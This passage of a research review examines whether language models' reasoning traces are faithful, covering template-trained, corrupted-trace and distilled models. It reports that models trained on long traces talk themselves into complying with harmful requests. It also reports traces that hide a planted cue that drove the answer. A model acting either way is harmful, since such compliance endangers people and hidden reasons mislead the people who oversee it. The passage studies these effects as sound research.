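The probe identified which quantities the answer required before the model wrote its first step, with 99.8% accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on problems with 23. Other probes detected whether one quantity depended on another, which quantities the model had already calculated and their values, and which it could calculate next. When the question came after the problem, the model represented the dependencies before reaching the question.

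The probes also helped predict mistakes. In more than half of the cases where a model wrote an unnecessary step, the probe had already marked that quantity as necessary. This links the model's internal state to its text, but only as a correlation. Showing that the model uses the information a probe detects requires intervening on that information.

Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, accepts that the models write the shortest solutions and finds this rather interesting. He thinks the planning result merely follows from this, since a system could not leave out every unnecessary step without first working out the solution. He is less impressed by the success on longer problems, which differ from the training problems only in length. He also rejects the claim that the models learned skills beyond what their training data required, because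 they learned to predict the next token and knowing which quantities depend on one another helps with that.

Puduppully and colleagues question whether short solutions are evidence of planning, because the training solutions were also as short as possible and the models might have learned to write short solutions from them. When the researchers trained a model on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of its traces at 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after the usual training. The model included nearly all the quantities it could have left out.

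In every training problem, the question is about the last quantity in the chain, on which nothing else depends. The researchers also tried keeping the problem's text and asking about a different quantity, as Ye and colleagues had done. In the salt marsh problem, for example, they might ask only for the salivary glands in each manatee, which makes both totals unnecessary. Among correctly answered problems generated with 20 operations, this change raised the share of traces with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities were needed to answer the original question, so the model was still partly following the steps for the kind of question it was trained on.

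This weakens the case for planning but does not overturn it. More than 90% of the correct traces for changed questions still contained no unnecessary steps, so the models usually adapted to the question. Even a model that always worked towards the end of the chain would need to know which quantities lead there. The experiment with longer solutions shows that training determines whether a model leaves out the other quantities, but it provides little evidence about how a model that omits them chooses its steps.

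If Ye and colleagues are right, the written steps are still an incomplete account, because they show the calculations but not how the model chose what to calculate. The solver's solutions never included this planning, though Ye and colleagues remark that a person might write it down on scratch paper. They found that models with more layers did better on these problems, and that deeper layers were better at recognising necessary quantities several steps away from the question. They add that a model would need less depth if its training text spelled out the planning.

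### How much the answer depends on the steps

Neither trace study measures causal faithfulness, and Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge this about theirs. The programs that generated both datasets would suit a mediation test, because they could calculate the correct answer after a change to the trace.

Without this test, the evidence has to come from comparing models, and its strength depends on the task. It is fairly strong for word problems with 15 operations, where the model that wrote correct steps got 98.8% right and a model of the same size with no trace got 24.7%. Learning the steps could conceivably have taught the first model to solve the problems internally, but the scratchpad experiments by Nye and colleagues found no significant benefit of that kind. For problems with up to four operations, the comparison is uninformative because the model with no trace got every one right.

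In the mazes, the models with irrelevant logs did at least as well on most tests, so accuracy gives no reason to think that the log's content matters. Some plans contradict an otherwise proper search, which is direct evidence that the log does not always determine the plan. This evidence doesn't show how often the log determines the plan when the two agree.

All these models are tiny by current standards, and except in the Qwen experiment, they were trained only on mazes or word problems. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all acknowledged that negative findings about smaller, open models may not hold for the newest ones. A pretrained model differs in at least one relevant way, because it has learned what the words in an explanation mean before it is fine-tuned on a template.

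## What do program-written explanations do to pretrained models?

Bhambri and colleagues tested whether pretrained models use a template's content by fine-tuning them on correct explanations, incorrect explanations or none, and comparing their answers.

### One template, filled correctly or incorrectly

Their program fills the template's two slots in a classification step that names the question type and a retrieval step that finds the facts that answer the question. In CoTemp QA, the set of questions about overlapping events, the types are four time relations: "equal", "overlap", "during" and "mix".

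To make an incorrect trace, the program puts a wrong type and a wrong fact into the same template and keeps the correct answer. One question is what other positions Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau held while he sat in Canada's House of Commons, from 1867 to 1874. In the correct trace, the relation is "mix" and the facts are his terms as Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate. In the incorrect trace, the relation is "during" and the fact is a false entry in the passage that lists him as Prime Minister of Albania in August 1874.

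The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 3,798 of these questions and tested them on 950 others. They repeated the experiment with MARCO, a set of questions people typed into Bing, and with bAbI, a set of questions about short artificial stories. They tried a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on CoTemp QA only. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each kind of training.

| Test set | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
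|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Models trained on correct traces did better than models trained on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons. They did better than models trained on answers alone in only two, once by 0.3 points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would usually have gained nothing from the template.

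The CoTemp scores are less precise than they look. They are probably plain averages over the four relations, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of the 950 test questions. If so, the 87 "equal" questions count as much as the 619 "during" questions, and each score has a sampling error of about two points. The 11-point advantage of incorrect over correct traces for Qwen3-1.7B is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the three versions of Llama-3.1-8B could be. Bhambri and colleagues say that the results for the larger model confirm their conclusions. Correct traces again bring no gain, but incorrect traces lose their advantage and do worst.

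One interpretation is that the models learn the structure of a trace and ignore its meaning, but the facts they put in the template's slots complicate this. Every incorrect training trace for CoTemp QA cited a wrong fact, yet the small models trained on these traces cited the right fact 57% of the time (Qwen) and 74% of the time (Llama). On MARCO, the models trained on incorrect traces cited the right fact 53% and 44% of the time, compared with 41% and 21% for those trained on correct traces. So the models trained on incorrect traces often had the relevant fact in their own trace when they answered.

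bAbI was the only dataset on which these models never cited the right facts. There, Llama-3.2-1B scored eight points lower than it did with correct traces, while Qwen3-1.7B scored the same. I think this is the cleanest comparison in the study.

### Does a correct trace predict a correct answer?

The paper reports that correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of test problems. On their project page, Bhambri and colleagues write that correct traces led to correct answers "only 28% of the time", which describes a share of correct traces rather than of all problems. The share of all problems is low whenever correct traces are rare, even if every correct trace comes with a correct answer.

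On bAbI, models trained on correct traces cited the right facts in 93 of the 376 test problems, and in 85 problems both the trace and the answer were correct. That is 23% of all problems, but at least 91% of those with a correct trace. Another 269 problems had a faulty trace and a correct answer, which is at least 92% of those with a faulty trace. The models were nearly always right on this test set, so a correct trace made no visible difference to the accuracy of their answers.

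The researchers also ran a chi-squared test, which compares the number of problems in each combination (trace right or wrong, answer right or wrong) with the numbers expected if trace accuracy and answer accuracy were unrelated. The results were 0.34 for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.93 for Llama-3.2-1B, both below the threshold of 3.841 for significance at the usual 5% level. The researchers concluded: "Hence, the null hypothesis is correct." Their project page describes trace accuracy and answer accuracy as "statistically independent".

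A chi-squared value below the threshold doesn't establish that trace correctness and answer correctness are independent, because the data may also be compatible with a substantial link. Suppose 100 of 950 traces are correct, and the final answer is correct for 53% of these and 44% of the other 850. The chi-squared value is then 2.93, the same as for Llama-3.2-1B, even though correct answers are nine percentage points more common with correct traces.

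The researchers also ran this test only on models trained on incorrect traces. That training data always paired incorrect traces with correct answers, which encouraged the models to treat the two as unrelated. Models trained on correct traces would have been a better test of whether correct explanations help.

### Incorrect steps in arithmetic

Incorrect traces did more damage in multi-step arithmetic, where a model relies more on the steps it writes. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, used a program to corrupt worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The program changed one equation, for example by multiplying instead of dividing, and recalculated everything that followed. They based the six types of error on mistakes a language model had made.

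In one study, researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of the data. The versions differed in the type of error, its position, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the trace, the answer or both were wrong. A problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts gave the right answer. The model solved 43.6% of problems after training on clean data, but only 13.8% on average when every example was corrupted. Correct traces with wrong answers did the most harm, and wrong traces with correct answers did the least. The last result fits the CoTemp findings, since the models there also had correct answers to learn from.

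Misra and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, which brought the average back to about 60% at every level of corruption. They also fine-tuned a model on only eight examples of a three-line template filled with random numbers, such as a trace stating that the sum of 655 and 115 is 26. After reinforcement learning, that model solved 69.3% of the problems, compared with 60.7% for the model first fine-tuned on clean solutions and 35.0% for one that wasn't fine-tuned first. They conclude that a model learns the form of an answer from fine-tuning and the reasoning from reinforcement learning.

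Part of that form is a fixed marker before the answer. The researchers' scoring program gives no credit to a model that solves a problem but omits the marker. With 32 attempts per problem, the model that had skipped fine-tuning solved 80.1%, so it could already do much of the arithmetic. The researchers also scored only final answers, so their scores don't show whether a model that recovered its accuracy also recovered correct steps.

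Incorrect traces from language models can be nearly as useful for training as correct ones. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared models trained on 22,222 long traces that ended in the right answer with models trained on 25,778 that ended in a wrong one. The models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the others' accuracy on mathematics. But a long trace with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps, unlike a template in which every slot is wrong.

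### What readers' ratings measure

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate explanations of CoTemp answers from 1 to 5. All participants saw the same five questions, each with only one of four kinds of explanation: correct templated traces, traces from the large reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of the R1 traces by another model, GPT-4o-mini, or GPT-4o-mini's after-the-fact explanations of those traces. Each participant saw the same kind throughout.

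| What participants rated | Template | R1 summary | R1 explanation | R1 trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand why the model concluded as it did | 4.86 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 3.31 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 3.33 |
| Consistent with the facts provided | 4.84 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 3.34 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 2.31 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 4.65 |

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) calls these figures medians, but they are probably means, since 25 people choosing whole numbers could hardly produce a median of 4.86. The paper reports that the template's lead over the R1 traces was statistically significant on every measure.

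The order was nearly reversed for accuracy. Training on R1 traces gave the most accurate answers for three of the four models tested, all except Qwen3-8B, and the templated traces were among the least effective. The researchers therefore recommend that developers produce explanations for users separately, rather than expect one text to serve both purposes.

Much of the difference in ratings probably comes from length, as people may simply prefer shorter explanations. An R1 trace can run to several hundred words where the template uses two sentences. On the first statement in the table, the summaries, which GPT-4o-mini had to keep under 100 words, closed about four-fifths of the gap between R1 traces and templates.

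The study labels the second and third statements "faithfulness". However, a rater who agrees that the explanation has no gaps is judging its coherence, and one who agrees that it fits the facts is judging its validity. Neither statement concerns what determined the model's answer, so the ratings measure plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg would expect.

Readers do badly when researchers ask them which parts of a model's reasoning caused later parts. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted earlier sentences from a model's trace, one at a time, and checked whether each deletion changed what the model wrote at a later point. They showed 80 people the trace and four earlier sentences, only one of which affected the later text, and asked them to pick that sentence. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected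 from guessing.

This test is harder than it sounds, because it measures what influences the wording of a later sentence, and that influence may have little to do with the argument. In the printed example, the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". A reader can follow the arithmetic and still not guess that deleting this remark changes what comes next.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a measure closer to what a reader wants to know. They define a step's importance as the change it makes to the probability of the model's final answer:

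```
importance = P(final answer, continuing after the step)
             − P(final answer, continuing from before the step)
```

To estimate these probabilities, they let the model continue 50 times from each point in its trace. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice suspected a mistake and checked its work, in similar words. Only one of the checks made a difference. It uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the traces identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but much less well than the noise in the estimates would allow. Special training helped them much more with traces that ended in a wrong answer than with those that ended in a correct one.

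Du and colleagues also found that fewer steps mattered in easier problems, so the comparison in the refund explanation may well have an importance of zero.

### Do models reason beyond the template?

A model might learn to write perfect explanations for the kind of problem it was trained on and learn nothing else. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on program-written problems helps models answer real questions that combine several facts. Some of the training problems are about fictional people, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" Others are arithmetic word problems from a generator called GSM-∞, which also supplies a worked solution for each.

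To compare training methods, they fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on solutions from the GSM-∞ generator and trained two others by reinforcement learning on the same type of problem, rewarding only correct answers. They then tested all four on new GSM-∞ problems and on HotpotQA, a set of real questions that each require facts from about two Wikipedia articles. HotpotQA scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one and have a maximum of 1.

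| Model | Test | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM-∞ (accuracy) | 2.4% | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA (F1) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM-∞ (accuracy) | 13.5% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA (F1) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Kabra and colleagues conclude that the gains from SFT on the generated task did not transfer to real questions, while those from reinforcement learning did. The table mostly supports this conclusion, but the smaller model's HotpotQA score rose from 0.36 to 0.40 after SFT. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the rise could be a small gain or chance.

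Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may also come from learning to format answers correctly. As a control, the researchers rewarded models only for putting their answer between the required tags. This raised the smaller model's HotpotQA score from 0.36 to 0.38 and the larger one's from 0.59 to 0.64. They consider these models unaffected by the control, but the larger model's gain from it is more than half of that model's improvement to 0.67. The case for transfer is therefore stronger for the smaller model.

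Reinforcement learning also improved the traces in one respect. Some real test questions come with known intermediate answers, such as the name of the person whose birthplace the question asks for. As training went on, Qwen3-0.6B mentioned more of these answers in its traces, although the reward depended only on the final answer. In the random-wall mazes, however, rewarding only the plan made valid traces rarer. The difference may be partly because mentioning the right intermediate answer is a looser standard than passing a check on every line.

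### One template at a time

Researchers can also test a model's use of templates by giving it a problem that needs two of them. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on simple tasks, each with its own pattern of explanation. One task was to find the next letter of the alphabet, and another was to multiply a letter's ASCII value (the number computers use for it). At test time, the model had to find the next letter and then multiply that letter's value.

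After ordinary training on both tasks, Qwen2.5-7B got only 3.6% of the combined problems right. All its traces followed only the multiplication pattern. It had learned both explanations but not how to write one after the other.

Yin and colleagues fixed this by inserting random letters between the question and the explanation in some training examples, inside tags that mark an earlier step. This taught the model to write its explanation after other text. At test time, they added a tag for the first part, let the model write, then added a tag for the second part. With these changes, 98.9% of traces followed both patterns, and 96.3% of answers were correct. This is a large improvement, but the researchers had to know how many parts a problem has and prompt the model for each one.

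More complete traces did not always come with better answers. On problems that combine joining letters with multiplication, the ordinary model followed both patterns in 32.1% of its traces but got 72.1% of answers right, so at least 40% of its answers were correct without both patterns in the trace. The new method raised the share of traces with both patterns to 81.3%, but accuracy rose only to 74.3%. The patterns were detected by matching text, which may have missed steps that the model wrote in other words. If it did not, the added explanation made the trace easier to follow but contributed little to the answer.

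### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

The results of Kabra and colleagues fit a popular summary of the field, from Chu and colleagues (2025), that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. But Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that SFT can generalise too, depending on how long training lasts, what the traces contain and how capable the model is to begin with.

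In one study, researchers trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces from a stronger model, keeping only traces with correct answers. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model was much better at mathematics but little better, or even worse, at other tasks, which is the usual finding. With further passes, its scores in programming, science and following instructions recovered and rose above their starting level. For the same number of training steps, repeating a small set of problems helped more than seeing a larger set once. On a test of graduate-level science, the model scored 44.1% before training, 46.8% after one pass through all the problems and 59.9% after eight passes through an eighth of them.

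Training on traces from one kind of problem can improve a model's performance on another. In the arithmetic game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, which takes a lot of trial and error. Training on traces from this game raised the same model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on real mathematics problems, with short solutions that left out the exploration behind them, raised it only to 17.0%. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general procedures from the game, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake.

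Weaker models did not benefit in the same way. One with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the long mathematics traces but kept writing long responses. The researchers suggest that such models imitate the surface of the reasoning. Both of the models that Kabra and colleagues fine-tuned were this small or smaller, so their negative result may be due as much to the models as to SFT. Ren and colleagues also compared the two methods on the 14-billion-parameter model, using the same problems and number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation.

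It is unclear how far this applies to templates. The Countdown problems are as narrow as anything a program might write, but a language model wrote the traces, and they contain false starts and corrections. A fixed template has neither. The refund explanation always goes straight to the decision, so a model can't learn from it how to notice a mistake or try another approach. If Ren and colleagues are right about what transfers, even a strong model should learn little from such a template that helps with other tasks.

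After training on the long mathematics traces, models also complied with harmful requests more often. They would begin with a warning, then justify helping, for instance by reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues found such self-justification in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests, compared with 31.0% after training on the same problems without the long traces and 6.3% before either kind of training. They suggest that the models had learned to persist past obstacles, including their own refusals.

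## What changes when a stronger model writes the explanations?

A capable language model can write an explanation for almost any answer, including in cases a template can't cover because its author didn't foresee them. In rationale distillation, developers fine-tune a student model on explanations written by a stronger teacher model. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run.

### From teacher to student

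In the basic procedure, the developer prompts the teacher to reason through each training question and answer it, discards every text that ends in a wrong answer, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* collected 20,000 explanations from GPT-3.5 for each of 18 datasets, asking again up to ten times when GPT-3.5 gave a wrong answer. It then compared a seven-billion-parameter student trained on the explanations with one trained on answers alone. The explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on each of the four sets of mathematics problems, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets.

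Filtering by answer is a weak check when there are few possible answers. In ten tries, a teacher that guesses at random has a 99.9% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right at least once, and an 89% chance on a question with five options. The refund decision has only two outcomes, so a bad explanation could easily pass the filter.

Some developers instead tell the teacher the correct answer and ask for reasons that support it, as in *SCOTT*. This removes the need for a filter, but the teacher then justifies a decision it did not make. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two related methods. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples many reasoning paths, often from the model being trained, and fine-tunes on the successful ones. In long-to-short distillation, a smaller or faster model learns from the best solutions of a model that reasons at length.

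The most studied student models come from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used its large reasoning model R1 as the teacher. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from R1 and used no reinforcement learning. The models therefore learned to write long traces purely by imitating R1.

### How a teacher's text differs from a template

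A teacher might explain the refusal on day 41 by writing that the refund window closed 11 days ago, or it might start with the policy and then turn to the order. A student can't predict such varied text by memorising one frame. But the developer can no longer check every slot with a simple program.

The teacher can also mention details the template has no slot for, such as the customer's flag. But if its input shows only that the staff refused a late order, it will probably cite the date, since that is the obvious reason. The explanation is then worded more freely but is no closer to the staff's real reason.

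Teacher models also make mistakes. *SCOTT* reports that, of 100 explanations by GPT-3, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. When asked to explain why the writer Sam Harris does not worship Shiva, the 20-billion-parameter teacher in the paper's experiments wrote that Harris is a Hindu, Shiva is a Hindu god, and Harris therefore does not worship Shiva. Those teachers are old and weak by current standards. But in 2025, when Jung and colleagues had a newer teacher explain programs without seeing the programs' logs, 27% of the explanations still failed a check for errors.

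Text that looks varied can still contain regularities that nobody planned. The explanation from Wadhwa and colleagues that begins "The answer is B because" gives away the answer in its first few words, and their teacher may well have started many others the same way. Other regularities are in how the reasoning proceeds. *ReJump* (2025) compared the structure of solutions from distilled models, their teachers, and the same models before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the models more like their teachers than like their earlier versions. A smaller share of the solutions they tried were correct, but they tried more solutions, and more varied ones, so they reached the right final answer more often. They seem to have learned to search more widely rather than to do better on each attempt.

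### Students that ignore their explanations

The 2023 *SCOTT* experiments tested whether students use the explanations they have learned to write. The researchers suspected two causes of unfaithfulness. If a teacher's explanations have little to do with its answers, a student learns to treat the two as separate. If the question alone is enough to predict the answer, the student can ignore the explanation.

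To get more relevant explanations, they changed how the teacher picks each token. The teacher computes the token's probability twice, once after seeing the right answer and once after seeing a wrong one:

```
score = log P(token | right answer)
        + log [ P(token | right answer) / P(token | wrong answer) ]
```

A token with a probability of 0.5 given either the right or the wrong answer scores −0.69. A token with a probability of 0.3 given the right answer and 0.1 given the wrong one scores −1.20 + 1.10 = −0.10, so the teacher chooses it even though it is less likely in both cases. The teacher was asked, for example, whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. With ordinary decoding, it wrote that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit. With this contrastive method, it wrote that the spine supports the body and that someone with back pain would not be able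 to pick strawberries.

To block the shortcut, the researchers also had the teacher argue for wrong answers, and trained the student to read each of these explanations and give the wrong answer it supported. In the refund example, the student would read the record of an order 41 days old, then "12 does not exceed 30", and learn to continue with "granted". The same question now appears with two answers, and the student can tell which one to give only from the explanation. A keyword marked these examples so that the student would not confuse them with ordinary ones.

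The researchers then replaced half of the tokens in each student's own explanations with random ones. Accuracy fell only slightly for students trained on human explanations, by as little as 1.1 percentage points on one set of commonsense questions. These students largely ignored what they had written, yet were slightly more accurate than the others. Students of the contrastive teacher lost more accuracy than students of the ordinary one, and training on arguments for wrong answers increased the loss further. Larger students were more accurate but scored lower on faithfulness.

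A large drop in accuracy may only mean that the garbled text confused the student, so the researchers also tried the opposite change and gave students explanations that the teacher wrote knowing the right answer. Accuracy rose most for the students that had been most sensitive to garbled text, which confusion can't explain. But the teacher's explanations may have revealed the answer.

Leakage also affects their main measure of faithfulness, the simple form of LAS, which does not adjust for it. Contrastive decoding favours words that fit only one answer, so it should raise this score even if the reasons are no better. Human raters did find some real improvement, judging that 63% of the contrastive explanations supported the answer, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones, though agreement between raters was only fair. One explanation they preferred cited figures that, if anything, undermine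 its claim. It argued that a dozen pickles are bad for high blood pressure because they contain 0.5 grams of sodium, out of a recommended daily intake of 2.4 grams.

### Which words help a student?

An explanation can also help during training even if the model doesn't use it to produce the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that student models trained to answer first gain as much from explanations with shuffled words as from intact ones. To find out which words were responsible, they used a standard method to estimate each token's influence on the answer, then kept only the 15 most influential tokens of each explanation (the average length was 36). The table shows the results for GPT-2 on simple physics questions, with all additions placed after the answer.

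| What followed the answer in training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 |
| Full explanation | 71.0 |
| Full explanation, shuffled | 70.6 |
| 15 most influential tokens | 71.3 |
| The same tokens, shuffled | 71.5 |
| Up to 15 words that people considered important | 67.1 |
| 15 words similar to the answer | 59.9 |

The shuffled versions contain no argument, so the argument cannot be the source of the gain. The last row shows that not just any related words will do. Useful words connect the question with the answer, as "strength" does in an explanation of why a bodybuilder throws a baseball faster than a nerd. The test has only 514 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the gap between the last row and the full explanation is far larger.

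Damaging the explanation mattered much more when it came before the answer. When the researchers replaced 60% of its tokens with blank markers, students did worse than those trained on answers alone, partly because they often kept writing blank markers until they ran out of space and never reached an answer. In another control, the researchers put a fixed number of meaningless tokens before the answer. This helped up to about 11 tokens but never as much as a real explanation, so extra computation can explain only part of the benefit.

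*Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper from Amazon, extended the idea to random words. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Three teacher models supplied 12 scores and 12 explanations for each conversation. The researchers averaged the scores and had one teacher merge the explanations into one. In all 18 combinations of dataset and rated quality, training on explanations gave a lower test loss on the scores than training on scores alone.

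They then replaced the explanations with random words from different sources. Words from a dictionary helped little, and on several test sets they did no better than no explanation. Words from the other explanations in the dataset helped more, and words from explanations of conversations with the same score helped slightly more than that. Real explanations helped most, reducing the squared error by 31% on average over the seven test sets for naturalness, while random words drawn according to their frequency in the explanations reduced it by about 11%.

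The vocabulary of the task seems to matter, perhaps because words such as "repetitive" or "robotic" direct the model towards features of a conversation that affect its score. Shah and colleagues suggest that the random words act as noise that stops the model from fitting the scores too closely, but noise alone wouldn't explain why dictionary words worked less well than words from the task. About a third of the gain remained without any sentences, so that part can't come from following an argument.

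The researchers also cut the real explanations short and found that the first 25 to 50 words gave nearly all the benefit. The teachers tended to open with their overall verdict, which is another unplanned regularity.

### Structure and content in long traces

These students learned from short explanations on questions that they could often answer directly, but a model may need a long trace to solve a difficult mathematics problem. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training after corrupting either the content of individual steps or the order of the steps. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

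| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

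The paper's own table gives the original model an average of 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. Their results on structure are convincing. After training on shuffled steps, the model opened more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training with two-thirds of the steps deleted, it used such words 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, without a matching gain in accuracy. In both cases the model had learned the wording of careful reasoning without learning to reason more carefully.

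The case that content matters little is weaker, because random errors tend to cancel out. If 70% of the digits in the training data are replaced with random digits from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, since 30% are untouched and a tenth of the replacements happen to be right. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies will still give the right digit the highest probability, so it can write correct arithmetic after training on mostly incorrect arithmetic. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the model can't learn which is right. This would explain the collapse to 2.7%. Consistent errors should do more harm, because a model trained on a template with a wrong limit of 14 days would learn that limit perfectly.

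Some of the differences are also tiny in absolute terms. One of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions but counts for a quarter of the average. Replacing half of the digits lowered accuracy on it from 40.0% to 36.7%, a difference of one question.

The model probably already had most of the ability it showed after fine-tuning. Updating fewer than 5% of its parameters worked about as well as updating all of them. On one test, fine-tuning helped about as much as letting the original model try each problem between 2 and 16 times and counting the best attempt. The traces seem to have taught the model when to check, backtrack and try again.

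When Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model on short worked solutions, which like the refund template never backtrack, its accuracy fell on all four tests. On the easiest test, it fell from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training on long traces for the same problems raised it to 89.2%. But the researchers measured only accuracy. A student model could reproduce its teacher's checking and backtracking perfectly and still leave out what determined its answer.

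### Does fine-tuning make traces less faithful?

In an early attempt to measure this, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mathematics, medical and commonsense questions. They then cut the models' reasoning traces short, reworded them or replaced parts with filler. Fine-tuning hardly changed the results for the GPT models. After training on one of the medical datasets or on the commonsense questions, Llama more often gave the same answer when its trace was cut short, which Lobo and colleagues count as a loss of faithfulness.

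Those two datasets contained only answers. Only the mathematics problems included worked steps, and the model trained on them kept more of its faithfulness. Training on explanations may therefore protect a model's use of its trace, but the subject matter also differed. Fine-tuning may also have damaged the traces themselves. In one printed example, the fine-tuned Llama responds to a case about a man with a painful eye by repeatedly writing that his condition is serious and needs immediate attention. Cutting such a trace short could hardly change the answer. The original model's response was also flawed, since it argued for herpes simplex (option C) and then chose herpes zoster (option D).

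Later studies compared distilled models with models trained by reinforcement learning. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked eight models multiple-choice questions on commonsense, law-school reasoning and science, and compared their answers before and after they wrote a reasoning trace. The three distilled models, all trained on R1's outputs, changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained by reinforcement learning.

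The distilled models therefore depend heavily on their traces, but perhaps only because their first answers are poor. They were much less certain than the other models at the start, and the chat models often reached the same final accuracy while changing far fewer answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the distilled models learned general procedures from R1's traces. They also note that DeepSeek did not train these models on human preferences, and that such training might have pushed them towards explanations that people like.

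They then planted cues, such as a professor's opinion, and tracked the probability of the cued answer through the trace. In two of the distilled models, the steps of the trace often raised this probability gradually without ever mentioning the cue, which also influenced the answer. In one of the reinforcement-trained models, the trace mentioned the cue, but the cued answer was already likely before the trace began. A trace can therefore influence an answer without disclosing what else caused it, or disclose the cause while having little influence itself, as with Models A and B in the refund example.

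In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. On grade-school mathematics, the answer changed for 88% of the sentences from OpenAI's o4-mini and for 91% and 93% from two R1 models, but for only 9% from GPT-5.4. They conclude that training by reinforcement learning is the best predictor of faithfulness in their sample.

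However, the two R1 models that Basu and Chakraborty tested have 32 and 70 billion parameters, while R1 itself has 671 billion. DeepSeek released the smaller sizes as distilled models. If they used these distilled models, the highest mathematics scores came from models trained by imitation alone, which would agree with the finding that distilled models rely on their reasoning traces.

High scores may also come from a model's sensitivity to disrupted text. When o4-mini classified film reviews as positive or negative, shuffling the sentences of its traces changed its answer 91% of the time. The order of the reasons should rarely matter for such a judgement, so the model may have been reacting to the disruption. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their estimate is biased if a model notices the edit and compensates for it.

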